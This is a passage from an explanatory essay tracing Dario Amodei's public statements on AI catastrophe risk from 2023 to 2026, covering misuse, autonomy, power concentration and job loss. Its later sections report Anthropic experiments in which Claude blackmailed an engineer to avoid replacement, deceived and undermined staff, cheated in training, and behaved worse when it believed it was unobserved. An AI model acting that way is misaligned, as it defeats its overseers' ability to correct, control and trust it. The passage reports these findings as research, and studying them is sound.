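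The policy also aimed to do less about states than Amodei's list might suggest. At ASL-3, Anthropic focused on terrorists, criminal hackers and industrial spies. It left states, and about ten other groups with comparable resources, to higher levels that it had not yet defined. It promised enough security at ASL-3 that a state could not steal a model "without significant expense", which is consistent with Amodei's admission to Patel that a determined state would succeed.

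In one passage Anthropic did consider a far larger disaster involving a state. It said it might substantially loosen its own restrictions if, for example, a rogue state were expanding its AI so recklessly that a "global catastrophe" was imminent, and AI could help defend against it. It would first consult governments and make its case in public. The rogue state might lose control of AI it had built too fast, without ever intending to misuse it. In Amodei's list that would be "something going wrong with the model itself", even though a government's ambition had caused it.

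## 2024 to mid-2025: misuse, autonomy and the abuse of power

Amodei gave Logan Bartlett his 10 to 25 percent range in October 2023 and seems not to have given another estimate of the chance of catastrophe for almost two years. He kept describing the dangers, but his emphasis changed. He had spent much of his Senate testimony on biological weapons. In November 2024 he said that the abuse of power worried him most, and in March 2025 he called economic worries "just as existential" as those about national security.

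### States on the misuse side

In April 2024, the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Amodei for The Ezra Klein Show episode *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* A blog reprinted the conversation as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. When Klein asked how anyone could release such powerful systems safely, Amodei discussed Anthropic's safety levels, which followed the two routes to catastrophe in the company's 2023 policy.

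Anthropic was still defining ASL-4, but Amodei described its misuse risk as coming from states. He worried that North Korea, China or Russia could use AI to strengthen their offensive military capabilities enough to gain a large geopolitical advantage. The autonomy risk still concerned models that could copy themselves.

He thought ASL-3 could easily arrive in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4 anywhere from 2025 to 2028. He felt that even ASL-4 was "maybe one step short" of models that would raise "truly existential questions".

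In his Senate testimony, Amodei had not described a change in the balance of power as misuse. He did with Klein, but his example is hard to place among the four components. A government with much better weapons might destroy a rival's cities, which would be misuse for destruction, or it might take what it wanted by threatening to destroy them, which would be misuse for seizing power.

Amodei also worried about companies like his own. As a private actor, he was "kind of uncomfortable" with the power that future models would bring. People sometimes asked him what he would do with the world once he had built a human-level AI, and he found the question disturbing, as if they were talking to a king. He saw "something undemocratic about that much power concentration". Klein was skeptical, and compared AI executives who talk this way to the sinner who prays for chastity, "but not yet". He pointed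 out that no investor wants the government to take over the company just when it becomes most valuable. Amodei agreed that Klein was right to be skeptical, and suggested that the government's role would become a serious question around ASL-4.

A company could gain this kind of power just by building the best AI, selling it lawfully and continuing to grow, without anyone misusing a model or losing control of one.

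Persuasion came up too, because Anthropic had just tested it. Its researchers asked people for their opinions on fairly uncontroversial subjects, such as rules for colonizing space, then showed them a 250-word essay by either a hired writer or an AI model and measured how much their opinions changed. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, was almost as persuasive as the hired writers, and slightly more persuasive when allowed to make things up. Klein thought the test understated the danger, since a real campaign could have an AI argue with each voter for as long as necessary. Amodei agreed, and said that ASL-4 would probably cover persuasion. Persuasion would more obviously help somebody win or keep power than help them kill people.

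### Autocracy in *Machines of Loving Grace*

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how well AI could turn out. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy and peace in the same way. He thought the better propaganda and surveillance AI made possible would be especially useful to autocrats, so a good political outcome would depend on people working for it.

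He proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI, at least for a while, by securing its own chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. More countries would then join, and the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing.

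The proposal shows how much the definition of misuse for seizing power depends on the word "illegitimate". Amodei wanted one group of states to gain overwhelming strength through AI, so he can't have regarded every such concentration of power as a catastrophe. Someone who trusts those states less might see a catastrophe in a future that Amodei would consider a success. The two could then give different estimates of AI risk while agreeing about what is likely to happen.

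### Why skill and intent have rarely coincided

A month after the essay, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it did not mean he had stopped worrying. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he names "perhaps the two biggest risks that I think about". The first, which he calls the "number one priority to prevent", is catastrophic misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second is autonomy risk.

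Amodei argues that somebody with a doctorate in a relevant field usually has a well-paid job and a reputation to lose. Even if such a person were completely evil, which most people aren't, they would have little reason to risk all that to do something horrific. Few people have had both the skill and the wish to cause mass harm, and he thinks this has protected humanity. His worry about misuse is that AI "could break that correlation" by giving the skill to people who have only the wish.

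In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that an ASL-3 model could let an unskilled person do things that now take a PhD in virology (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He estimated that without safeguards, the number of people able to do such highly destructive things would rise from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if they could:

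30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03 people both willing and able

30,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 30 people both willing and able

The rise is steeper if, as Amodei argues, experts are less inclined to mass murder than other people. If only one in ten million of today's experts were willing to commit it, the first result would be 0.003, and the number of potential attackers would grow ten-thousandfold instead of a thousandfold.

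Most of these 30 people would probably fail, and few of those who succeeded would cause a civilization-scale catastrophe. Amodei could therefore make catastrophic misuse his first priority and still give it a small share of the 10–25 percent.

The argument also has less force for governments. As Amodei told Fridman, states can already do many of these things because they can hire the experts. A dictator is restrained partly by his need for soldiers, police and clerks who will carry out his orders. AI could weaken that restraint too if machines did these people's work, which would make the regime much harder to resist or overthrow.

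Amodei was fairly calm about autonomy risk. Developers were giving models broader tasks, and might eventually give them whole companies to run, while it remained very hard to understand in detail what the models were doing. Fixing one kind of bad behavior tended to create another. But he compared the problem to making airplanes, cars and drugs safe, and didn't think it was unsolvable. Under the latest version of its policy, Anthropic tested for this risk by measuring whether a model could do parts of AI research itself, which Amodei said would make it truly autonomous.

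### "The thing I worry about most"

About 100 minutes after naming the two biggest risks, Amodei compared them with a third. Fridman had asked where people would find meaning as AI did more and more of the work. Amodei said he was optimistic about that but worried about "economics and the concentration of power". He said that when things have gone wrong for humans, it has often been because humans mistreated other humans.

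The concentration and abuse of power worried Amodei "maybe in some ways even more than the autonomous risk of AI", and more than the question of meaning. He then called it "the thing I worry about most". He had in mind autocracies and dictatorships, where a small number of people exploit a large number.

Amodei has rarely ranked the dangers so directly. He says "maybe" and "in some ways" when he compares the abuse of power with autonomy risk, but he doesn't hedge his next sentence. Fridman opened the episode with a shortened clip in which Amodei says he worries more about the abuse of power. The clip leaves out autonomy risk, so Amodei seems to be comparing the abuse of power only with economics or meaning.

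He didn't mention biological weapons in the comparison. Taken literally, "most" puts the abuse of power above them too, but earlier in the interview he had called catastrophic misuse his "number one priority". The two remarks are probably compatible. He made the earlier one while explaining Anthropic's scaling policy, which is about what the company should test for before it releases a model. He may have thought that biological attacks were the more pressing problem for Anthropic while dictatorship was the larger problem for the world. He may also have been thinking only of the subjects at hand when he said "most".

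Amodei uses superlatives quite freely in any case. At the CFR event four months later, he said the thing "disturbing me the most right now" was that the public didn't realize how much AI might change. That lack of awareness might lead the world to prepare badly, but it isn't itself a catastrophe.

The danger that worried him most was not necessarily the worst one he could imagine. Elsewhere in the Fridman interview, while explaining why nobody wins if AI companies compete by cutting corners, he said that "in the most extreme world" they build an autonomous AI and the robots enslave everyone. He added that he was half joking, but he did call it the most extreme thing that could happen. So he may have thought autonomy risk had the worst possible outcomes but worried more about the abuse of power, perhaps because he thought it more likely or because history has so many examples of it.

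### Early 2025: the race with China, and jobs

In February 2025, Schneider (2025) interviewed Amodei about AI competition for *ChinaTalk*. They discussed how advanced AI could affect democracy and how readily models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, generated information about bioweapons.

A few days later, governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. In a public statement, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and named three subjects that needed more attention. The first was keeping democracies in the lead, so that authoritarian countries couldn't use AI to dominate the world militarily. The second was security risks, which included both the misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists and autonomy risk. The third was economic disruption. The statement thus covers all four components and lists seizure of power first. Amodei didn't present this as an order of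 probability. It suits a message to governments, which can control chip exports more easily than they can align a model.

At the end of the month he discussed the arms race with China again, along with his fears for the next two years, in *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork.

At CFR in March he said the race mattered because whoever establishes dominance in AI will have "military and economic dominance everywhere". He called controls on the export of advanced chips to China the most important policy for American national security in any field. He said autonomy risk could threaten all of humanity but was, for now, "a kind of speculative thing". He thought it was the danger on which China and the United States might manage some limited cooperation, as with nuclear safety, especially if strong evidence appeared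 that it was imminent.

Calling a danger "speculative" means there is little evidence for it, but it can still be probable. The remark helps explain why Amodei gave more time to China. He could point to a real rival government and chips, and to a recent Chinese model that had matched American engineering, whereas the hostile AI was still hypothetical.

In the same conversation, the writer Esther Dyson suggested that humans and their business models were a bigger risk than AI itself. Amodei wouldn't choose between them. He answered that misuse by humans was "a big risk", that the difficulty of controlling AI systems was too, and that nobody should treat one as a distraction from the other. He placed his imaginary country of geniuses in Antarctica and asked whether an existing country owned it, whether individuals could misuse it and what it intended. He may have named misuse before autonomy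 because Dyson had asked about humans.

Amodei compared economic worries with national security ones while summarizing the advice Anthropic had sent to the White House. He expected AI to become better than almost all humans at almost all things. He thought the most divisive outcome would be for AI to suddenly take over a random half of all jobs, because society would be telling half its members that they were useless. But if AI raised economic growth to 10 percent a year, governments might collect enough tax to manage the disruption.

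He was talking about tax policy, the distribution of wealth and how people would find a purpose, so "existential" can hardly mean extinction here. The word shows how seriously he took the subject, but not that he included it in his estimate. His view had also changed somewhat since November, when he told Fridman that work in a world where AI is better at everything was "another one of the grand problems", separate from misuse and autonomy. In May 2025 he made his public forecast about entry-level office jobs.

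### When he would call for a slowdown

In July 2025, Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Amodei on the Big Technology podcast, promising that his guest would "fire back at those who call him a doomer" (The Singju Post, 2025). Amodei said that he and Anthropic probably appreciated AI's benefits more than anyone, and that he felt obliged to warn about the risks because the world could be so good if people got everything right.

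He rejected the label angrily, partly because his father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later, so he knew the harm slow progress could do. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes his emotion about the death and his dispute with Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amodei called it an "outrageous lie" that he wanted to control the AI industry himself, a kind of power he had told Klein he was uncomfortable with.

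Amodei said he would call on developers to slow down a lot if models became much more powerful while the techniques for controlling them stayed as they were in 2025. He said he was warning about the risks early so that a slowdown wouldn't be necessary.

This condition is about autonomy risk. Better control over models would not stop a government from abusing an obedient one, and might even help it, as Amodei had argued to Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. So the danger he had said worried him most was not the one that would make him call for a slowdown. His view of China probably explains why. If democracies slowed down and China didn't, they would lose the lead he wanted them to have, so his fear of autocracy was a reason to keep going. He had also told Klein that stopping for one year in 2027 was probably feasible, but stopping for ten would be "really hard", because other countries would build the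 models anyway.

Amodei told Kantrowitz there was "maybe 20 or 25% chance" that models would stop improving at some point in the next two years, in which case his warnings would look silly. Readers could mistake that figure for his p(doom), and it is close to the 25 percent chance he gave seven weeks later that things go really badly. But if models stopped improving, most of the dangers on his list would be delayed or would never arrive. The "70 or 80 percent" he mentioned at CFR is also about progress. It was his confidence that models as capable as Nobel Prize winners would arrive within about two to four years.

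### A separate component or a kind of misuse?

| Date | Occasion | Dangers, in the order he raised them | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Ezra Klein Show | Biological and cyber misuse; autonomy risk; concentration of private power; misuse by states; economic disruption | ASL-4 is "maybe one step short" of existential |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace*, on power only | Autocrats who use AI for propaganda and surveillance | AI won't favor democracy as it favors health |
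| November 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Catastrophic misuse; autonomy risk; economic disruption; abuse of power | Abuse of power is "the thing I worry about most" |
| February 2025 | Statement after the Paris summit | Authoritarian dominance; misuse and autonomy risk together; economic disruption | None beyond the order |
| March 2025 | CFR, in reply to Dyson | Misuse by humans; autonomy risk | Each is "a big risk" |
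| July 2025 | Big Technology podcast | National security; economic disruption; loss of control | Only the last would make him call for a slowdown |

Amodei's statements differ on whether seizing power is a separate danger or misuse by a state. In 2023 he told Patel that a small group's takeover of the world would be misuse, and in April 2024 he included states on the misuse side of ASL-4. But when he later spoke to Fridman, he used "catastrophic misuse" to mean attacks that could kill thousands or millions of people, and he raised dictatorship much later in the conversation, as a different concern. The Paris statement also lists authoritarian dominance and misuse separately. In the Antarctica example, which country owns the geniuses is a different question from which individuals might misuse them.

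Separating misuse from the abuse of power is useful in practice because the two need different defenses. When a terrorist misuses a model, he gets it to do something its developer tried to prevent, and the developer can respond with filters and better security. Those measures would not stop a government that trains its own model to watch its citizens, because the model is being used as intended. Amodei proposed export controls and a coalition of democracies to counter that danger, and he wanted some form of public oversight for AI companies. By early 2025 he was in effect treating seizure of power as a separate component of the risk, even though Anthropic's safety levels had no separate category for it.

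The distinction matters for any attempt to add up the risks. Let D be a catastrophe from misuse for destruction and S a catastrophe from misuse for seizing power. If "misuse" covers both, then:

P(misuse) = P(D) + P(S) − P(D and S)

Suppose someone puts misuse in this broad sense at 10 percent, made up of 4 points for destruction and 6 for seizing power, with no overlap. If they later list seizing power separately, the two still total 10 percent. A reader who added the 6 percent for power to the old 10 percent for misuse would get 16 percent and count the same dictatorships twice. Amodei's list could therefore grow after 2023 without any increase in his estimate.

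## September 2025: 25 percent, with job loss on the list

On September 17, 2025, Amodei opened the Axios AI+ DC Summit in Washington with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. When Jim VandeHei asked for his p(doom), Amodei said "I really hate that term", according to Axios. He then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

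Axios added that he had given 25 percent before. He had actually given a range with 25 percent at the top, so this time he dropped the lower end. He gave no reason for the change in the reported exchange.

VandeHei's question came with Axios's definition of p(doom), the chance that AI destroys humanity. A June Axios column had already applied that definition to Amodei's 10–25 percent. If Amodei accepted the definition, his 25 percent doesn't include unemployment. But he objected to the term and answered with his own phrase, which doesn't mention extinction.

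### A list with one witness

According to one secondary account of the interview, Amodei named three dangers just before giving his 25 percent estimate: the model acting autonomously in dangerous ways, ending up on the bad side of national security trade-offs, and "a job thing that goes in a very bad direction". If the account is accurate, this is the first of his three public estimates that he tied to job loss.

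The support for it is thin. Axios ran at least four pieces that quote Amodei from the summit, and none includes the list. Neither does Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, although its writer cites the YouTube recording and quotes both men at length. The article's full headline does attach the 25 percent to "job losses and security risks", which would match two of the three items. The writer may have heard Amodei connect them with the number, or he may just have combined the interview's main subjects in one headline. He isn't always careful with details, since he reports the forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs as one about white-collar jobs in general.

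The omissions are weak evidence against the list, because journalists routinely cut a spoken answer down to its most quotable sentence. Amodei had also raised the same three subjects on the Big Technology podcast seven weeks earlier: national security, economic disruption and loss of control. He probably said something close to this at the summit. But until somebody checks the recording, only one account supports the exact words and their position just before the number.

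### The model, and the chips

The first item is clearly autonomy risk. VandeHei asked whether Anthropic feared creating a monster. Clark replied that the company worried about it a lot, and that this was why it had invested so much in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behavior. He compared it to an MRI scan. If researchers find that a model doesn't "think in the right way", they can retrain it.

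In March, Amodei had called autonomy risk "speculative". By September he had more evidence, though all of it came from tests. In one, Anthropic gave Claude 4 access to emails which suggested that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair, as Axios reported in May. In June, Anthropic published a study in which chatbots used deception and tried to steal corporate secrets in fictional scenarios. Such behavior would be dangerous in a much more capable model, though nothing in these tests came close to a catastrophe.

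The second item is harder to interpret. At the summit, the trade-off Amodei discussed was the sale of advanced chips to China. The Trump administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell there and to take 15 percent of the revenue. Amodei thought that America's lead in chips might be its only remaining advantage over China. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes him as saying that selling the chips was "mortgaging our future as a country". That afternoon's newsletter, Axios (2025), has a stronger remark, that the policy "could be the single most disastrous national security decision made in this term".

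Other speakers disagreed about which side of the trade-off was worse. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, accepted export controls on the most advanced chips but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, measured American success by market share, which meant the country could also lose by selling too little.

For Amodei, the bad side is presumably a world in which China catches up or pulls ahead. Since he expected the leader in AI to dominate everyone else, the item most likely refers to the misuse of AI to seize power. Losing the lead would be a catastrophe only if it led to something worse, such as authoritarian rule over other countries, or a war that one side starts because it fears such rule. "Trade-offs" might also include decisions within a democracy, such as how much AI surveillance to allow for security, but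 nothing in the reported remarks supports that reading.

### The forecast behind the "job thing"

Amodei had made his best-known prediction about work four months earlier, in an interview with Axios. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He thought most of the workers at risk were unaware of this, and that companies and governments were "sugar-coating" what was coming.

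He gave no probability for this forecast. According to Axios' *Washington's next big debate*, he said at the summit that "you can't be sure" when change is exponential, but that the outcome was "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt it had to warn people.

*AI CEO says technology 'moving very quickly,' could soon replace more jobs*, by Delouya for CNN, makes Amodei sound more certain than he was at the summit. It applies his words "This is already happening" to the replacement of jobs. In the longer quotation in Windows Central, those words follow a remark that Claude now writes the vast majority of the code used to support Claude and design its successor. Amodei added that he didn't know whether the change had "fully diffused out into the world yet". Unless he said "This is already happening" twice, he was talking about programming at Anthropic and other fast-moving companies, not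 mass unemployment.

The predicted unemployment would be very bad by American standards, but not unprecedented. The rate reached 10 percent in October 2009 and almost 15 percent in April 2020, and it was about 25 percent in the worst year of the Great Depression. The bottom of Amodei's range matches a severe recession, and the top approaches the Depression's peak. The cause, however, would be new. Workers who lost their jobs in 2009 could hope for similar ones when the economy recovered, but people whose work an AI system does for a fraction of the price may not have that hope.

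Even so, Amodei didn't describe mass unemployment as entirely disastrous. In May he told Axios about a possible future in which AI has brought a cure for cancer, 10 percent annual growth and a balanced budget, but a fifth of the population is out of work. It is hard to say whether that future belongs in the 25 percent or the other 75 percent. Growth that fast would give a government a lot of money to support the unemployed, and a person might reasonably prefer that future to the present.

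So "a very bad direction" seems to require more than the forecast. In the same interview, Amodei explained what else could go wrong: "The balance of power of democracy is premised on the average person having leverage". Ordinary people have that leverage because they create economic value. They can strike or quit, and the state depends on their taxes. If AI does the work, they lose this power while wealth concentrates among a few people, who may have little reason to listen to them. Amodei said that things then become "kind of scary". This outcome resembles the misuse of AI to seize power, but it could happen without anyone planning it or misusing AI.

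Whether job losses lead to the political outcome Amodei fears also depends on what governments do. One of his suggestions was a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. He said at the summit that the state would probably need to provide for people during a transition. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, replied at the end of the event that this view underestimates the resourcefulness of people and the private sector. If either government support or private resourcefulness works, even very large job losses need not lead to that outcome.

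The worst case therefore requires both that the jobs disappear and that the response fails, so it must be less likely than the job losses alone. It also can't be more likely than 25 percent if it is one of the outcomes inside that number. But Amodei could have thought that 10–20 percent unemployment was more likely than not, and still have counted only a small part of those futures as things going really, really badly.

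The early evidence on the forecast is mixed. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei had already softened his position by May, when another Fortune (2026) article reported that he was open to the Jevons paradox, the idea that when something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that the demand for labor rises. The forecast hasn't failed yet, since "one to five years" from May 2025 runs until May 2030, but it looks weaker than it did when he gave his 25 percent estimate.

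### The lists of 2023 and 2025

| Danger | October 2023, as IBTimes UK quotes him | September 2025, in the secondary account |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk | Named, as something wrong "with the model itself" | Named, as the autonomous danger of the model |
| Misuse for destruction | Implied by "misusing the model" | Not named, but national security could cover it |
| Misuse for seizing power | Probably implied by misuse by organizations and nation states | Probably implied by national security trade-offs |
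| War between states | Compatible with "inducing conflict" | Compatible with national security trade-offs |
| Economic disruption | Not named | Named, as "a job thing" |

Autonomy risk comes first both times and is the only danger Amodei names directly in both. Job loss is the clear addition, which fits his growing emphasis on economic worries that year.

Bioweapons seem to have dropped off the list. Amodei's 2023 quote didn't name them either, but it included the word "misuse", which covered them, and the 2025 quote doesn't. He still worried about them. Mediafax's *Lider din industria AI, avertisment dur*, citing the Financial Times, reports that four months after the summit he wrote about individuals developing biological weapons that could kill millions of people or, in the worst case, destroy all life on Earth.

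He may have put bioweapons under national security, as he in effect did after the Paris summit, when he grouped misuse by terrorists with other security risks. Or they may not have come to mind, since he had been talking about chips and jobs, and two of the three items are about those subjects.

### How bad is "really, really badly"?

Unlike the 2023 wording about human civilization, "really, really badly" doesn't indicate the scale of the harm. It could mean extinction, or ten years of mass unemployment followed by the election of strongmen in several large countries.

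The inclusion of job loss is the best reason to think that he was counting less severe outcomes than before. Economic disruption could easily make things go "really, really badly" in the ordinary sense, but it could damage civilization as a whole only after a long chain of events. But VandeHei had asked about doom, and someone who answers that question with "really, really badly" probably means something worse than an economic depression. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took him to mean threats to "societal systems", existential risks, badly misused AI and runaway outcomes, but that list is the journalist's own. It includes misuse, which Amodei reportedly didn't name, and omits job loss, which he reportedly did.

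Amodei also described the good outcome differently. In 2023 the alternative to catastrophe was that "everything goes fine", while in 2025 it was that things go really, really well. A mediocre future might just about count as fine, but it wouldn't meet the 2025 description. Since the two numbers again add up to 100, a mediocre future is even harder to place than it was in 2023.

He may expect one extreme or the other. Someone who thinks a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a few years away has some reason to doubt that life will carry on as before. But he is unlikely to have put the chance of a mixed result at zero, particularly since he had described one himself in May. More likely, he left out the middle to simplify. In that case, the 25 percent includes some mixed futures and the 75 percent includes others, and he may never have decided which belong where.

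A civilization-scale catastrophe would count as things going "really, really badly" on any reading, so Amodei's probability for one can't have been above 25 percent that day. If the phrase also covered less severe outcomes than his 2023 estimate did, that probability could have been well below 25 percent.

### A definition or a few examples

If Amodei did list the three dangers before he gave the number, that order suggests he might have meant the number to cover them. He also kept returning to the same three subjects that year, which supports this reading because it suggests he had a settled view of how AI could go wrong.

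Amodei seems to have meant the list as examples, not a complete definition. If it were complete, and national security didn't cover bioweapons, an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people would fall outside his 25 percent, and presumably under the 75 percent in which things go really, really well. He can't have meant that. His phrasing was also loose. People say "a job thing" when they are reaching for an example, and he was on stage, answering a question whose central term he had just said he hated.

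His later remarks also suggest that the 25 percent was a rough answer. In September 2026 he told CNN that he had used probabilities as a simplified way to convey a real danger of very bad outcomes, according to Arab 48's *أمودي يرفض اختزال مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي في نسبة مئوية ثابتة* (2026). The remark isn't decisive, because he made it a year later, when he had reasons to avoid giving another number. But a person who uses a percentage this way doesn't normally calculate it from separate estimates for models, China and jobs.

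The list therefore makes more sense as a set of examples than as a complete list. This matters more for bioweapons than for jobs. If the one account of his words is right, the 25 percent includes a sufficiently terrible "job thing" on either reading, because he named it. It includes bioweapons only if the list was incomplete or he meant "national security" to cover them, and at least one of these is very likely true.

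## January 2026: five classes of risk and no number

Four months after he said 25 percent on stage in Washington, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, his longest account of how AI could go wrong. It came out on January 26, 2026, and runs to about 20,000 words, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Kahn is the journalist Amodei told "maybe 10% or 20%" in Utah in 2023. In the essay, Amodei gives no percentage for catastrophe overall or for any single danger. He explains how each danger could unfold and how much harm it could do, and sometimes compares the dangers.

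All of this rests on an assumption about what Amodei calls powerful AI, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. Amodei sees "a decent chance" that such a model arrives within one or two years, and a very strong chance within the next few. AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and he thinks AI may be only a year or two from building its own successor without help.

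### Autonomy risk: neither inevitable nor negligible

Amodei distinguishes whether an AI "country of geniuses" could take over the world from whether it would. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance if it tried. The best counterargument he knows is that the geniuses have no bodies, but they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars, design better robots, or pay people to do things for them.

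He rejects two extreme answers to the question of whether it would try. One, which he believes Yann LeCun holds, is that models will do only what their developers train them to do, so there is no more reason to fear them than to fear a robot vacuum cleaner turning murderous. Amodei replies that models have already shown deception, blackmail, cheating and other behavior that nobody wanted. He compares training a model to growing something rather than building it.

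The other extreme answer is that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. Developers train a model on a huge variety of tasks, the argument goes, and gaining power helps with almost all of them. The model therefore learns either to seek power for its own sake or to work out, each time, that it needs some. It then carries this habit into the real world and takes control at humanity's expense. Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, clean-sounding stories about AI often turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from, instead of pursuing one narrow goal. Later training mostly selects among these personas.

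Amodei's own position is in between. He thinks models develop strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of these behaviors will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, first to individuals and eventually perhaps to humanity. He doesn't think anyone needs a single story of how this happens, and he offers several. A model might decide to exterminate humanity because people eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat every other player. It might come out of training with a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a human, or it might enjoy power as a fictional villain does, without calculating that power is useful.

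Amodei therefore denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability". Nobody has measured that probability. He is saying that theory alone can't show misalignment to be probable, so he could still think that the evidence makes a catastrophe 2 percent or 20 percent likely.

Much of Amodei's evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude began to deceive and undermine the company's employees. In another, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could, saying that this would help them understand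 the environments.

Critics have called such experiments artificial. Amodei answers that the second one used real production training environments, and that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody will notice until too late. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would keep the others in check, since companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could all fail together. He doesn't think companies can rely on testing before release either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some tests as tests, and a model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

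Even so, he is optimistic that better training, interpretability, monitoring and some legislation can deal with autonomy risk. He worries most about the behavior of the least responsible companies, so some of the probability he gives to this class must come from models that other companies build, however well Anthropic controls Claude.

### Misuse for destruction: why biology comes first

In the second class, the models follow their users' instructions and anybody can rent one. Amodei repeats his 2024 argument that few people have had both the skill and the wish to commit mass murder, and adds some exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefense researcher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult also tried to produce Ebola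 but failed, and Amodei writes that none of these people had the ability to make contagious weapons.

AI could change this by working like technical support. Over weeks or months, a person of average ability would describe what had gone wrong at each stage, and the model would help them fix it, until they had a virus to release. Amodei expects that, with enough malicious people in the world, one of them would eventually kill millions.

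Of the ways people could misuse AI for destruction, biology worries Amodei "by far" the most, because the possible death toll is very large and defense is difficult. A disease spreads by itself, while governments have to organize detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Criminals and states already use AI in cyberattacks, but he thinks these are much less likely to kill people and that defenders have some hope of keeping up.

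His worst case is mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove, and enzymes evolved to fit only one version. If someone made bacteria from the mirror-image molecules, it's possible that nothing on Earth could digest them, and they could crowd out all other life. Scientists who warned about this in 2024 thought mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Amodei suggests that AI far more capable than today's might help somebody make them much sooner. He concedes that such risks "might seem unlikely" but wants people to take them seriously because the consequences would be so large.

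The essay also gives some evidence on the forecast Amodei made to the Senate in July 2023, that within two or three years AI might supply all the missing steps for a biological attack. He writes that models are approaching the necessary knowledge "or may already have reached" it. In mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and the company released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. By January 2026 he thought models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, through the whole process. If so, his forecast was roughly right, though the evidence comes from his own company. Even tripling the chance of success may matter little if that chance was tiny to begin with.

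Gene synthesis companies could block some attacks by checking their orders, and Amodei wants the law to require this screening. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

The objection Amodei respects most is that few people may have a motive to release a virus. It might infect the attacker, he couldn't choose its victims, and the attack would take months of patience that most disturbed people lack. Murderers also tend to copy one another, and biological attacks may never catch on. Amodei grants that humanity could get lucky but thinks it would be foolish to rely on that. The September 11 hijackers were patient, and one attacker would be enough even if the motive is very rare.

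He would bet against an attack the moment it becomes widely possible. Across millions of people and a few years, though, he sees "a serious risk of a major attack". A small annual risk does add up. If the chance were 3 percent a year, to take a made-up figure, the chance of at least one attack in five years would be:

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

Amodei writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", which is near the low end of what could plausibly count as a civilization-scale catastrophe. If only one in ten major attacks were bad enough to count, they would add about 1.4 percentage points to a total like his 25 percent.

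### Misuse for seizing power: who worries him, in order

Amodei opens his discussion of the third class by saying that people should worry about it "likely substantially more" than about individuals and small groups who want destruction. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman that the abuse of power worried him most, but he didn't compare it directly with biological weapons as he does here.

The danger begins inside a country, where a dictator with powerful AI would no longer depend on people to carry out his orders. His government could send armed drones to follow every citizen. It could read everyone's communications and list its opponents, including people who had never openly disagreed with it. It could give each citizen an AI companion that spent years shaping their opinions. It could also use AI as a "virtual Bismarck" to advise it on strategy.

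The government could then move against other countries. If it alone had powerful AI, Amodei writes, they would be as outmatched as mice at war with humans. Its lead might grow, since each generation of AI helps to build the next. The result could be a global dictatorship.

He ranks the groups that might do this "in order of severity":

| Rank | Who | Why they worry him | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
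| 1 | The Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, autocratic, and already running a high-tech surveillance state | China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity |
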